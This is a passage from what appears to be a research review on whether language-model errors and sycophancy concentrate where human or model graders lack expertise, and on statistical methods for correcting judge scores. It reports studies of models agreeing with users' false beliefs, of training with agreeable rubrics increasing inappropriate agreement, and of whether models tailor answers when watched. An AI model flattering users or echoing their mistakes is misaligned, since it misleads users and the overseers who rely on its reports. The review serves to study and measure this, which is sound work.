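Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, put biographies of educated and uneducated users before 750 reasoning tasks. They found no significant difference in accuracy across six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, and the averages for the two kinds of user differed by 0.1%. The tasks may explain why this result differs from Poole-Dayan's. TruthfulQA offers popular misconceptions as possible answers, and a model playing an uneducated person might pick them. Reasoning tasks often have no popular wrong answer. In Poole-Dayan's study, GPT-4 and Llama did significantly worse with less educated users only on the TruthfulQA questions designed to mislead models.

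*Who's Asking?* (2025) comes closer to repeating the original finding. Users with a basic reading level got less accurate answers than advanced readers, particularly from Claude Sonnet models, which often answered them wrongly or steered them towards simpler material. In many cases, credulous users also got less accurate answers than sceptical ones. This would fit with models having learned which users are easily satisfied, but a model that adopts the user's outlook could produce the same pattern.

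*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared the advice that six commercial models gave on quitting smoking. Five of them covered fewer of the study's seven categories of fact for experts than for novices, in some cases by more than one category. The models may have left out what specialists already know, so the advice to experts wasn't necessarily less accurate. All six models also mentioned prescription medicines far less often to teenagers than to older users, partly for good clinical reasons. Counting facts can therefore underrate answers that suit the user.

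Furtmann and Gerard (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked OpenAI and Anthropic models to review short descriptions of clinical research methods. Half contained a serious flaw, and the user claimed one of three levels of expertise. The models passed a flawed description as sound in only 3 of 2,100 reviews, too few to show whether novices fared worse. They often made the opposite mistake of recommending major revisions to sound descriptions, in 14.5% of reviews for Anthropic's model and 48.8% for OpenAI's. These rates showed no association with the user's claimed expertise, and this result is more informative because there were more errors to compare.

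### When the user states a wrong belief

Users often say what they think the answer is. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small open models exam questions in which the user proposed a wrong answer and, in some prompts, claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert. When users gave no level of expertise, the models agreed with 63.7% of their wrong answers on average. Claiming a different level changed any model's agreement rate by at most 4.4 percentage points. In the two models whose internals the researchers examined, the representations of the three kinds of user largely overlapped. These models had about 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may distinguish users better.

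Despite the null result, novices could get less accurate answers than experts simply because they make more mistakes for the model to agree with. Suppose a novice proposes a wrong answer to 30 of every 100 questions and an expert to 5. A model that agrees with 64% of wrong beliefs would mislead the novice about 19 times and the expert about 3 times, even if it had no information about either user.

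Jain and colleagues also found no significant effect of demographic factors, but the factors they tested were gender and political views. All the participants were college students, so the study can't show whether education or expertise matters. It does show that information about a user can change a model's answers. The researchers asked models for advice about personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. When a model received a profile summarising a student's past conversations, the share of replies that found no fault with the user rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but did not change significantly for GPT-5.1. For some models, long conversations with no information about the student also increased agreement, so part of the effect doesn't come from adapting to a particular person.

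Tests with mistaken users have another problem, because deferring to an expert can be reasonable. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is 80% sure of its own. If a user who is right 95% of the time disagrees, the model's answer now has only a 17% chance of being right:

0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

If the user is right only 60% of the time, the chance is still 73%. A sensible model would defer to the first user but not the second. In an experiment where every user is wrong, that model would be less accurate with experts than with novices. If it also tended to give novices worse answers, the two effects could cancel out.

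Current models respond to signs that a source is reliable. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models questions that they could answer correctly, along with a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models accepted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from a credible outside source than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. The study didn't vary the user's own expertise, and it doesn't settle how much weight a user's claim to be an expert deserves.

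The models least likely to adopt a user's suggestion also tended to be less likely to adopt one from a credible source. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and the credible source's in 27%, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Half of these suggestions were right and would have corrected a mistake. A developer who makes a model defer less to users might therefore also make it less likely to accept an expert's correction.

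Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models were trying to please whoever would read the answer. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's wrong belief had a similar influence in both cases. This counts against models deliberately tailoring false answers to their audience. It doesn't rule out a habit learned from approval, since such a habit could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

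### Which results show an effect of training

Most of these studies compare users of a finished model, so they can show that a user's biography or stated belief changes the answers, but not why. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that raters with little expertise reward answers that confirm their beliefs, and that training may also discourage models from answering people they might misinform.

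Sharma and colleagues found that as RLHF on Claude 2 proceeded, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to what the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes about who wrote a poem. Some of this behaviour was present before RLHF began, so earlier training probably contributed. When they used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. The effect therefore depends on the method and the starting model as well as on the reward.

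Bhattacharjee and colleagues have the clearest evidence that grading can cause inappropriate agreement. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a model judge favour agreement. For each value, they trained one copy of the small model Llama 3.2 3B with a rubric that emphasised it and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies and the second in 36.9%. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10 and was in the same direction for all 20 values. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went both ways. The experiment didn't vary how much the judge or the user knew.

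The same study checked whether human preference data favor agreeable replies, but it didn't train models on the data. In the table, a positive number means people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
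| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is modest and often strongest when the user is right, which weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. But a model trained on many true claims could still learn to associate agreement with reward, and then agree with false claims too.

Chatbot Arena is the most relevant of the three datasets because its voters judge answers to their own questions. They clearly favoured answers that agreed with false moral and interpersonal claims. The analysis doesn't separate voters by expertise, so it can't show whether novices and experts rewarded different answers.

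None of these studies trained one model on novices' approval and another on experts', so the last step in the argument, that a model learns to answer according to the user's expertise, is untested. It is still plausible, because Yue and Vance found that grading errors carry over to new questions when they depend on something the model can recognise, and a user's description of herself is easy to recognise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that all 14 models they tested inappropriately agreed with the user more often when a profile of the user came just before the question. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, while a profile of a different person made little difference. Models therefore adjust their agreement to the person asking, but the study didn't isolate the effect of what the person knew.

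## Where finished models err, field by field

Counting a finished model's errors doesn't require knowing how its developer trained it, but it does require experts or exact checks, because weak graders would overlook many errors. If errors concentrate where graders are weakest, models should do worst in the fields graders know least. That pattern could have other causes, but its absence would be evidence against the level claim.

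### Simple questions

*Humanity's First Exam*, the study that found a rank correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy, used questions that need no special knowledge. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Others involve simple sums, reordering letters or reading a chart. Eighteen models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered each of 544 questions six times without tools. Four people also answered each of 315 candidate questions, with pen and paper but no calculator or search engine.

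People scored lowest in mathematics and algorithms, where they got 76% right, while models scored highest there, with 98%. In vision, people had their highest score, 84%, and models had their lowest, 83%.

The study found that models did badly where people do well. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, even though anyone can check a count of coffee mugs. The level claim predicts the opposite, if people are best at grading what they are best at doing.

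This is weak evidence about grading, because someone who makes an arithmetic mistake without a calculator may still notice the same mistake in a model's working. The researchers also deliberately chose questions that people can solve with common sense rather than expertise. Human accuracy varied by only eight points between the four broad categories, probably more because of carelessness than ignorance. A chemist and an accountant would differ far more on the pH question.

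The researchers also kept only questions that at least one of five models had failed. They scored people on all 315 candidates but scored the 18 models on the 136 that passed later checks, so people and models can be compared on the order of the categories but not on the percentages. The order seems reliable, because the scores of the five models used to pick the questions followed it on all 315.

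Developers can also train models on mathematics with exact checks. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, describes using rule-based programs to reward logic and code, model-based checkers for science and mathematics, and a learned judge for tasks without a verifiable answer. If a program or a reference answer determines the reward, people's weakness at sums hardly matters. The models' 98% would then fit the level claim, because the graders used in training were strong.

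Exact checking can't explain the whole pattern, since the number of mugs in a photograph is as definite as the answer to a sum. But a program can produce endless sums with their answers, whereas a person usually has to count the mugs. Perception may also be a separate weakness. The researchers grouped similar questions in fours and measured the share of groups that a model always got right. Letting Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer raised this share by 42 percentage points in mathematics and algorithms but by only 3 in vision.

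### Right answers marked wrong in physics

Low scores on leading benchmarks had suggested that models struggle with advanced physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers check six of these benchmarks. The reviewers blamed the model if it gave a wrong answer to a sound question, and the grader if it rejected a right answer. They blamed the benchmark if the question was ambiguous or incomplete, or if the reference answer was wrong.

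In one question, a rope ties three balls together and a fourth ball rests on top. The model gave the tension in the rope as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The reference answer, √6P/18, is equal to this, but the grading program gave the model no credit. Another question was how long an electron took to reach a detector, but it included no distance or speed. The grader marked the model wrong for answering that the information was insufficient, because the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds.

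| Benchmark | Benchmark at fault | Grader at fault | Model at fault | GPT-5.6-Sol's score, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% → 87.5% |
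| All six | 194 (63%) | 95 (31%) | 19 (6%) | – |

Before the corrections, a developer comparing these scores would have concluded that GPT-5.6-Sol was very weak on the problems in PRISM-Physics and strong on the undergraduate exercises in UGPhysics. After the corrections, PRISM-Physics had the highest score of the six tests, and the range of scores shrank from 70 points to 16, so most of the apparent concentration of errors came from the tests.

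Graders who reject right answers can produce this effect even when a model is equally accurate in every field. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly in two fields, and graders reject every wrong answer but also reject 5% of right answers in one field and 50% in the other, the measured error rates are 14.5% and 55%. The accountant's mistakes instead make the model look better in chemistry than it is, so weak grading can raise or lower a field's measured error rate.

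Some of the differences between benchmarks may be real. After correction, the older model Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88–91% on the three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and exams, but 55–78% on the three that experts wrote from scratch. Unlike GPT-5.6-Sol, it had no tools for the expert-written questions, so the gap isn't due to the physics alone.

The 6% is not the share of all rejected answers that were really wrong, because for the first four benchmarks in the table, reviewers saw only questions on which the grader had rejected every one of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts. They couldn't find wrong answers the grader had accepted, or errors the model made on only some attempts. On HLE-Physics they blamed the model in only eight cases, yet about 21% of its attempts on the corrected set were wrong. The scores before and after correction also cover different questions, because the researchers dropped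 those they didn't repair.

Even experts found the causes hard to separate. Two reviewers checking the same question disagreed in 56 of 196 cases, and a third reviewer decided. In 22 of the 56, they disagreed about whether the model had caused the error. Those 22 disagreements outnumber the 12 model errors finally recorded for those four benchmarks, so the exact share of model errors is uncertain. But even if that share were two or three times as large, most cases would still have other causes.

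HLE-Physics is part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 668 questions sound and repaired 1,143. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or reference answer had been wrong. The team repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle what is correct. They marked the other 689 as uncertain, including some from fields with looser conventions. Correcting a benchmark can therefore raise scores in easily checked fields while leaving faulty questions in others.

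### Medicine, law and finance

Within medicine, model accuracy varies by specialty. *Hx2Dx* (2026) tested seven models on 1,000 diagnostic cases that required a conversation before the diagnosis. The models did worst in pulmonology (lung disease), where on average 26.9% of their diagnoses were at least partly correct, compared with 36.1% in infectious diseases. Roughly the same specialties were hard for every model.

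Other studies rank the specialties differently. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that models did well in emergency medicine and badly in niche surgical fields, and suggested that their training data included more on common conditions. But in *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), which used exam questions with known answers, emergency medicine was the worst specialty. When all the models agreed on an answer there, they were wrong about twice as often as average.

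The kind of task may explain part of the conflict. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that safety scores differed between specialties even for prompts of similar length, but its cardiology prompts mostly asked for an interpretation of test results, while those in surgery and neurology mostly described a patient. A ranking of specialties may therefore partly reflect the type of task. None of these studies measured how well graders knew each specialty, and pulmonology is not an obscure one.

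The type of error may be more informative than the specialty. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built 100 cases from questions that doctors had sent to specialists in ten fields, including pulmonology. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated each possible action in a case. They gave similar ratings to 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. Following a model's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

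An omission is hard to notice without expertise, because an incomplete answer can look complete. A chemist, for example, would probably not notice that Anna's deadline is missing. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found a similar pattern in business cases, where models lost marks more often for incomplete answers than for lacking knowledge. Training on weak graders' verdicts would leave errors of this kind. But omissions could also be common because complete advice requires many separate items. In addition, the automatic grader that Wu and colleagues used often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it.

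Comparisons across professions fit no single explanation well. *Xpertbench* (2026) scored four leading models on 245 tasks with rubrics written by experts. The best scores were 85% in finance, 83% in the humanities, 66% in law, 59% in education and 50% in science and engineering. If scores depended mainly on how exactly answers can be checked, science and engineering should have come near the top and the humanities near the bottom. However, the experts may have set harder tasks in science, and rubrics in physics and history don't share a common scale.

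Exact checking seems to matter more within finance. *FrontierFinance* (2026) found that AI agents extracted data well but fell short at producing reliable financial models that a client could use and an auditor could follow. Extracted figures are easier to check than the soundness of a whole model.

Some tests can't show whether models are worse at medicine or law than at other subjects, because their makers looked for failures. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report, identifies specialised professions as an area for improvement. The developer then built tests in medicine and law from topics on which its model made significant errors. In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven AI systems passed only 21% of evaluations on 32 difficult cases chosen from real patients.

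### Languages with little text

Languages make a cleaner comparison, because researchers can set the same kind of task in each and check the answers exactly. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) tested models in 101 languages on pairs of sentences that differed in one word ending. A model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. They tested each model before and after post-training. The table gives averages for the largest model in each of six families.

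| Web text in the language | Languages | Before post-training | After post-training | Share of accuracy above guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion tokens | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 7% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% | 9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 13% |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% | 18% |

The models were much worse in languages with little text, but graders can't have caused this gap because it existed before post-training. The gap between the top and bottom rows was 32.5 points before post-training and 32.0 after.

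Post-training still seems to have done more damage in languages with little text. The last column shows that they lost a larger share of what the models had known. Chen and Jumelet also compared sentence pairs on which a model had been equally sure of the right choice before post-training. The odds of losing the right choice were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the bottom group as in the top one, in every model family. (A model that is close to guessing will also gain some pairs by luck, which may be why average accuracy fell no further there.)

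Chen and Jumelet couldn't tell which part of post-training caused the loss, because the developers don't publish their methods. Most post-training data is in widely used languages, so too little training in other languages could explain the loss even if the grading was accurate. The study also had no models trained on correct verdicts, so it can't measure migration.

### Why three causes usually coincide

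A language with little training text usually also has few expert graders and few exact ways to check answers. Many specialised fields have all three shortages too, so it is hard to tell which one causes the errors.

Specialists write much of the text about their field, so when a field has few specialists, developers have little text to train on and few graders to hire. Model judges are trained on similar text, so they tend to be weak where the models they grade are weak. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), for example, model judges scored answers more leniently in languages with less text.

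When answers can be checked exactly, a program can often generate practice problems and grade the answers without an expert, which makes up for shortages of both text and experts. An exact check also removes disagreement between raters, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies as a source of noise in rewards based on human preferences. Without an exact check, a developer needs experts to write examples and judge answers, and experts are hardest to find in the fields with the least text.

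Weak judging can accompany a finished model's errors without causing them, because the model and its judges may lack the same knowledge. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 open models on nine sets of problems and found that models generally judged answers best on the tasks they could solve. Using a judge to filter answers helped most in mathematics and logic, where checking an answer often takes less knowledge than producing one.

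Management has many experts and a large literature, but no exact test of whether a research idea is good. According to *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, leading models were close to chance at judging such ideas, and the best scored 38.8%. Models fine-tuned on institutional records did better than both the leading models and the majority vote of an expert panel. The leading models seem to have lacked a suitable training signal rather than text about management. Because institutional records reflect human judgments, the fine-tuned models learned to predict the field's verdicts, which may not always be right.

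A shortage of experts also makes errors harder to measure. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) found that four leading models preserved the meaning of medical texts as well in languages with little training text as in languages with a lot. That would be evidence against scarce training data as the cause of errors, at least in translation. But the study relied on automatic measures, partly because bilingual experts are scarce for some of these languages. If the measures are less accurate in those languages, they could miss errors.

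## How to measure whether errors have moved

If graders miss more errors in one field than in another, the error rates they report can hide a real difference between the fields or create a false one. A researcher who wants to know whether training moved errors therefore has to measure the graders' accuracy in each field and correct the reported error rates before comparing models trained on different verdicts. Statisticians have published methods for both steps. The comparison of trained models described below is a proposal that builds on those methods, and nobody appears to have carried it out in full.

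### Testing the graders

To measure a grader's J in a field, a researcher has the grader judge answers that experts have already checked. Some should be the model's own answers, unaltered. The researcher can make others by adding errors to correct answers, and so produce as many wrong answers of a chosen kind as the test needs.

In *EduPanel*, experts saw an AI judge's scores for teaching videos, including 26 planted errors, and rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection, they rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the accurate scores. The difference between these rates gives a J of 0.34.

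J depends on where the researcher draws the line between accepting and rejecting. AUC, which Wang used to compare judges, avoids this choice by using the whole scale. Suppose the accountant gives two right answers a 5 and a 3, and two wrong answers a 4 and a 2. She rates the right answer higher in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so her AUC is 0.75. The experts' AUC was 0.77. With yes-or-no verdicts, AUC equals (1 + J)/2, which would be 0.67 for the experts, so reducing their five-point ratings to accept or reject would have lost information.

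The experts often noticed a bad score without acting on it. They revised their own scores in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and in 17% of cases where it was accurate. A developer who trains on final scores should therefore calculate J from those scores rather than from what graders notice while scoring.

Detection also depends on which errors a researcher chooses to plant. The experts rejected 29% of planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Spotting these errors required no outside knowledge, but one of the videos happened to contain an error that did require it. The narrator said DNA is copied in the first phase of meiosis, but it is copied before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation when they rated the video unaided, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

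A test of field knowledge needs many errors like that one, mixed with errors that any careful reader could catch. If the accountant catches misplaced decimal points in chemistry but accepts a pH of 8, she probably lacks knowledge of the field. If she misses both, she may just be hurrying.

### When planted errors mislead

Planted errors can be detectable without knowledge of the subject. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tests whether models can find errors in medical physics calculations. Leaving a factor out of a calculation also removes the text about it, so the faulty worksheets tend to be shorter. A rule that flagged unusually short worksheets would catch 38% of the planted errors, with false alarms on at most 2% of correct worksheets in any group. Its J would be about 0.36, slightly above that of the *EduPanel* experts.

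Errors that a model makes on its own can be harder to detect than planted ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a score used to decide whether to withhold a model's answer to a question about a database. When the researchers planted errors of the kinds that model judges were supposed to catch, the system withheld 70–90% of the answers, but it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced itself. It also withheld about a third to two-fifths of the right answers used as controls. If those controls were typical, the score barely separated right answers from the model's own wrong ones.

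A test with only wrong answers can't measure false alarms. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting key clauses, acknowledges this limitation. *EngTrace* (2025), an engineering benchmark, avoids it by showing each judge a faulty step and, separately, the same step without the fault. A judge gets credit only if it flags the faulty version and not the correct one. Four model judges each labelled at most about a third of the conceptual faults as errors.

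An overall mark also may not show whether a grader noticed an error. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), model graders gave a project an average of 95%. The researchers then planted a different error in each of seven copies, and only invented data changed the marks substantially. The copy that claimed a causal effect when the analysis could show only an association still averaged 93%. The graders may have missed that error or thought it minor. Asking them to point out the faulty passage would distinguish the two.

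### Correcting the scores

Graders accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, so the share they accept isn't the model's accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The share of answers accepted is

acceptance = accuracy × true positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate

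Solving for accuracy gives

accuracy = (acceptance − false positive rate) / J

Suppose graders accept 80% of a model's answers in each of two fields.

| Field (illustrative) | Accepted | True positive rate | False positive rate | J | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong graders | 80% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 83% |
| Weak graders | 80% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 67% |

The model makes twice as many errors in the weakly graded field, although the raw scores are identical. The researcher must measure the graders in each field separately, because applying one pooled pair of rates to both fields would make the corrected scores identical too.

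Uncorrected scores can also make a model look worse than it is. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. This judge overrates models that are less than 75% accurate and underrates more accurate ones, because a more accurate model produces more right answers for the judge to reject and fewer wrong ones for it to accept.

The correction is less precise when J is low, because dividing by J magnifies every sampling error. If T and F are the true and false positive rates, the standard error is approximately

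(1/J) × √[ acceptance × (1 − acceptance)/n + (1 − accuracy)² × F(1 − F)/m₀ + accuracy² × T(1 − T)/m₁ ]

where n is the number of answers the graders judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers used to measure the graders. Suppose experts have checked 100 wrong and 100 right answers in each field, and n is very large. The 95% margin of error is then about 4 points in the strong field and 17 in the weak one.

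In the weak field, the researcher would do better to ignore the graders and have the experts judge a random sample of answers. With 200 answers, the margin of error would be about 6.5 points. Lee and colleagues' conditions imply that, when a grader is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers, the correction can beat expert grading alone only if J is above about 0.71. None of the seven model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark.

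Another method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the graders' score by subtraction instead of dividing by J. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it, experts check a random sample of the model's own answers, and the researcher subtracts the average difference between the graders' and experts' verdicts on that sample from the graders' score on the full set. If graders accept 80% of the sample and experts accept 67%, the researcher subtracts 13 points. A refined version, PPI++, gives the graders' verdicts less weight when those verdicts are less informative. With very weak graders, it relies almost entirely on the experts' sample.

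### Measuring again after training

Training changes a model's wrong answers, so the graders' error rates can change even if the graders stay the same. Suppose that graders in the weak field accept 86% of answers after training, up from 80%. With the old rates, the corrected accuracy is (0.86 − 0.60)/0.30, or 87%, an apparent gain of 20 points. But if training has made errors harder to spot and the false positive rate has risen to 0.78, J falls to 0.12 and the corrected accuracy is (0.86 − 0.78)/0.12, or 67%, the same as before training.

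Lee and colleagues' correction still works if the model becomes more or less accurate, as long as the graders accept the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong answers as before. Training the model on the graders' verdicts is likely to change those shares.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly the correction can fail when a judge's error rates differ between two models. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, its J was 0.38 on those by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those by Gemma 3 12B. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead under each method.

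| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known correct answers | 4.8 points | – |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate expert samples | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result worse. Using separate rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Even PPI++ greatly overstated Gemma's lead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with its uncertainty, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

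The damage is usually smaller. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), taking a correction measured on one AI agent and applying it to another raised the average error in comparisons between agents from 4.3 to 6.7 points. These studies compare different models rather than one model before and after training, but training can cause the same kind of differences in a model's answers.

The researcher should also keep the graders the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that replacing a model judge can change the scores even if every answer stays the same. Human graders can change too. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) proves that if all raters become stricter together, it is impossible to tell from their scores alone whether the raters changed or the system got worse. A simple precaution is to shuffle the answers from before and after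 training and have the same people grade all of them during the same period, without knowing which answers came from before training.

### Comparing with a model trained on the truth

Once a researcher has reliable error rates for each field, she can measure whether errors have moved. She trains two copies of the same model on the same questions, one on the graders' judgments and the other on correct verdicts.

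| Illustrative result | Before training | Trained on the truth | Trained on judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the strongly graded field | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Errors in the weakly graded field | 50% | 35% | 45% |
| Gap | 10 points | 15 points | 25 points |

Training on the truth widened the gap by 5 points, perhaps because the weak field is harder to learn, and training on judgments widened it by 15. Migration is the difference between the two final gaps:

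(45 − 20) − (35 − 20) = 10 points

Economists call this kind of calculation a difference-in-differences. They often assume that two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy they are studying. Here the model trained on the truth shows how much each field would have changed under correct grading, so the calculation doesn't need that assumption. The starting error rates cancel out, but comparing them with the final rates shows whether each field improved.

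In this example, the ratio of the two error rates and the weak field's share of all errors also rise, but they don't always move in the same direction as the gap. Suppose the graders are poor in both fields, each field has the same number of questions, and the results are as follows.

| Trained on (illustrative) | Strong field | Weak field | Gap | Ratio | Weak field's share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
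| The truth | 5% | 20% | 15 points | 4.0 | 80% |
| Judgments | 15% | 35% | 20 points | 2.3 | 70% |

Training on judgments moved 5 points of error to the weak field when measured by the gap, but made errors less concentrated when measured by the ratio or the share. All three figures are correct. The gap is the most relevant to users because it shows how many more wrong answers they get per hundred questions in the weak field. The ratio shows whether training removed a similar proportion of errors in each field. The share also depends on how many questions come from each field, so changing the mix of questions can change it even if the model stays the same. Researchers should choose a measure before seeing the results, because afterward they could pick one to support either conclusion.

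A researcher should count refusals separately from false answers, because graders who reject too many answers can teach a model to refuse. She also needs questions with settled answers, which rules out some of the fields where graders are weakest, including those where experts disagree about what a good answer is. Experts should still check the reference answers, since physicists who re-graded leading benchmarks found many of the reference answers wrong.

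### Separating expertise from difficulty

The comparison with correct verdicts shows that bad grading caused the extra errors, but not that the grading was bad because the graders lacked expertise. Answers in the weak field might be longer, or the graders might have had less time for them. To separate these causes, the researcher can have a group of physicists and a group of lawyers each grade the same physics and law answers under the same time limits. She then trains one model on each group's verdicts and a third on correct ones.

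| Model trained on (illustrative) | Errors in physics | Errors in law |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists' verdicts | 22% | 40% |
| Lawyers' verdicts | 36% | 34% |
| Correct verdicts | 18% | 28% |

Law is harder for this model, which makes 10 points more errors there even when trained on correct verdicts. But difficulty can't explain why the model trained by lawyers is 14 points worse than the physicists' model in physics and 6 points better in law. If the lawyers had merely been less careful, their model would have been worse in both fields. Assuming that expertise matters equally in the two fields, its effect is the average of the two differences:

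(14 + 6) / 2 = 10 points

The lawyers' verdicts also seem to be worse in general, which adds 4 points to the physicists' advantage in physics and takes 4 points from the lawyers' advantage in law. Each group's verdicts leave extra errors even in its own field, 4 points for the physicists and 6 for the lawyers. The researcher couldn't see these extra errors without the model trained on correct verdicts.

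Before training any model, the experimenter should measure how well each group of evaluators judges answers in each field. If physicists judge legal answers as well as lawyers do, the experiment can't test whether evaluators' expertise affects where errors concentrate.

The groups must also grade at least some of the same answers, or a strict group's low scores could be mistaken for a sign of bad answers. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses a method from educational testing that needs this overlap. It estimates the quality of each answer together with each rater's strictness and tendency to avoid extreme scores. The paper applies the method to 15 raters' scores of news summaries. A model called T5 had the highest raw average, but two models trained on human feedback ranked above it after the adjustment. The method adjusts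 for how raters use the scale but not for what they know. The accountant who accepts a pH of 8 isn't lenient in general, so the researcher would still need answers of known correctness to find her mistake.

If one model trains on both fields, what it learns in one could carry over to the other and shrink the effect. This setup is more realistic than training a separate model for each field, because developers usually train on many fields together. Separate models would show the effect of the verdicts without this carry-over.

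The design is expensive because professionals have to grade enough answers for both training and testing. A cheaper version would start from correct verdicts and edit them to copy each group's mistakes, much as Yue and Vance set twelve verdicts by hand. The edits should copy which errors each group accepts as well as how many, because models can learn to repeat systematic errors.

### How many expert verdicts are needed

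The number of answers needed follows from the usual formula for comparing percentages. Suppose experts grade a separate random sample for each model and field, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a real shift and a 5% risk of a false alarm. She then needs

answers per model and field = 7.84 × (sum of p(1 − p)) / shift²

where p is the error rate for each of the four combinations of model and field, and 7.84 reflects the chosen risks. For the 10-point shift from the earlier example, with error rates of 20%, 20%, 35% and 45%, this is

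7.84 × 0.795 / 0.10² ≈ 620

She needs about 2,500 expert verdicts in all. Giving both models the same questions reduces the number, because the models tend to get the same ones right and wrong. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, about 310 questions per field are enough, for a total of 1,250 verdicts. Detecting a 5-point shift would take roughly four times as many.

The physics and law example needs only about 170 answers per field for each of the two models trained on human verdicts. The effect of expertise is easier to detect there because it appears in both fields, in opposite directions.

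### How much cheap graders can save

Cheap graders can replace some of the expert verdicts, but least where they are weak. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, studied the saving when a judge grades any number of answers and experts check a random sample. The largest share of expert labels that an unbiased method can save equals the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. In terms of J, this is

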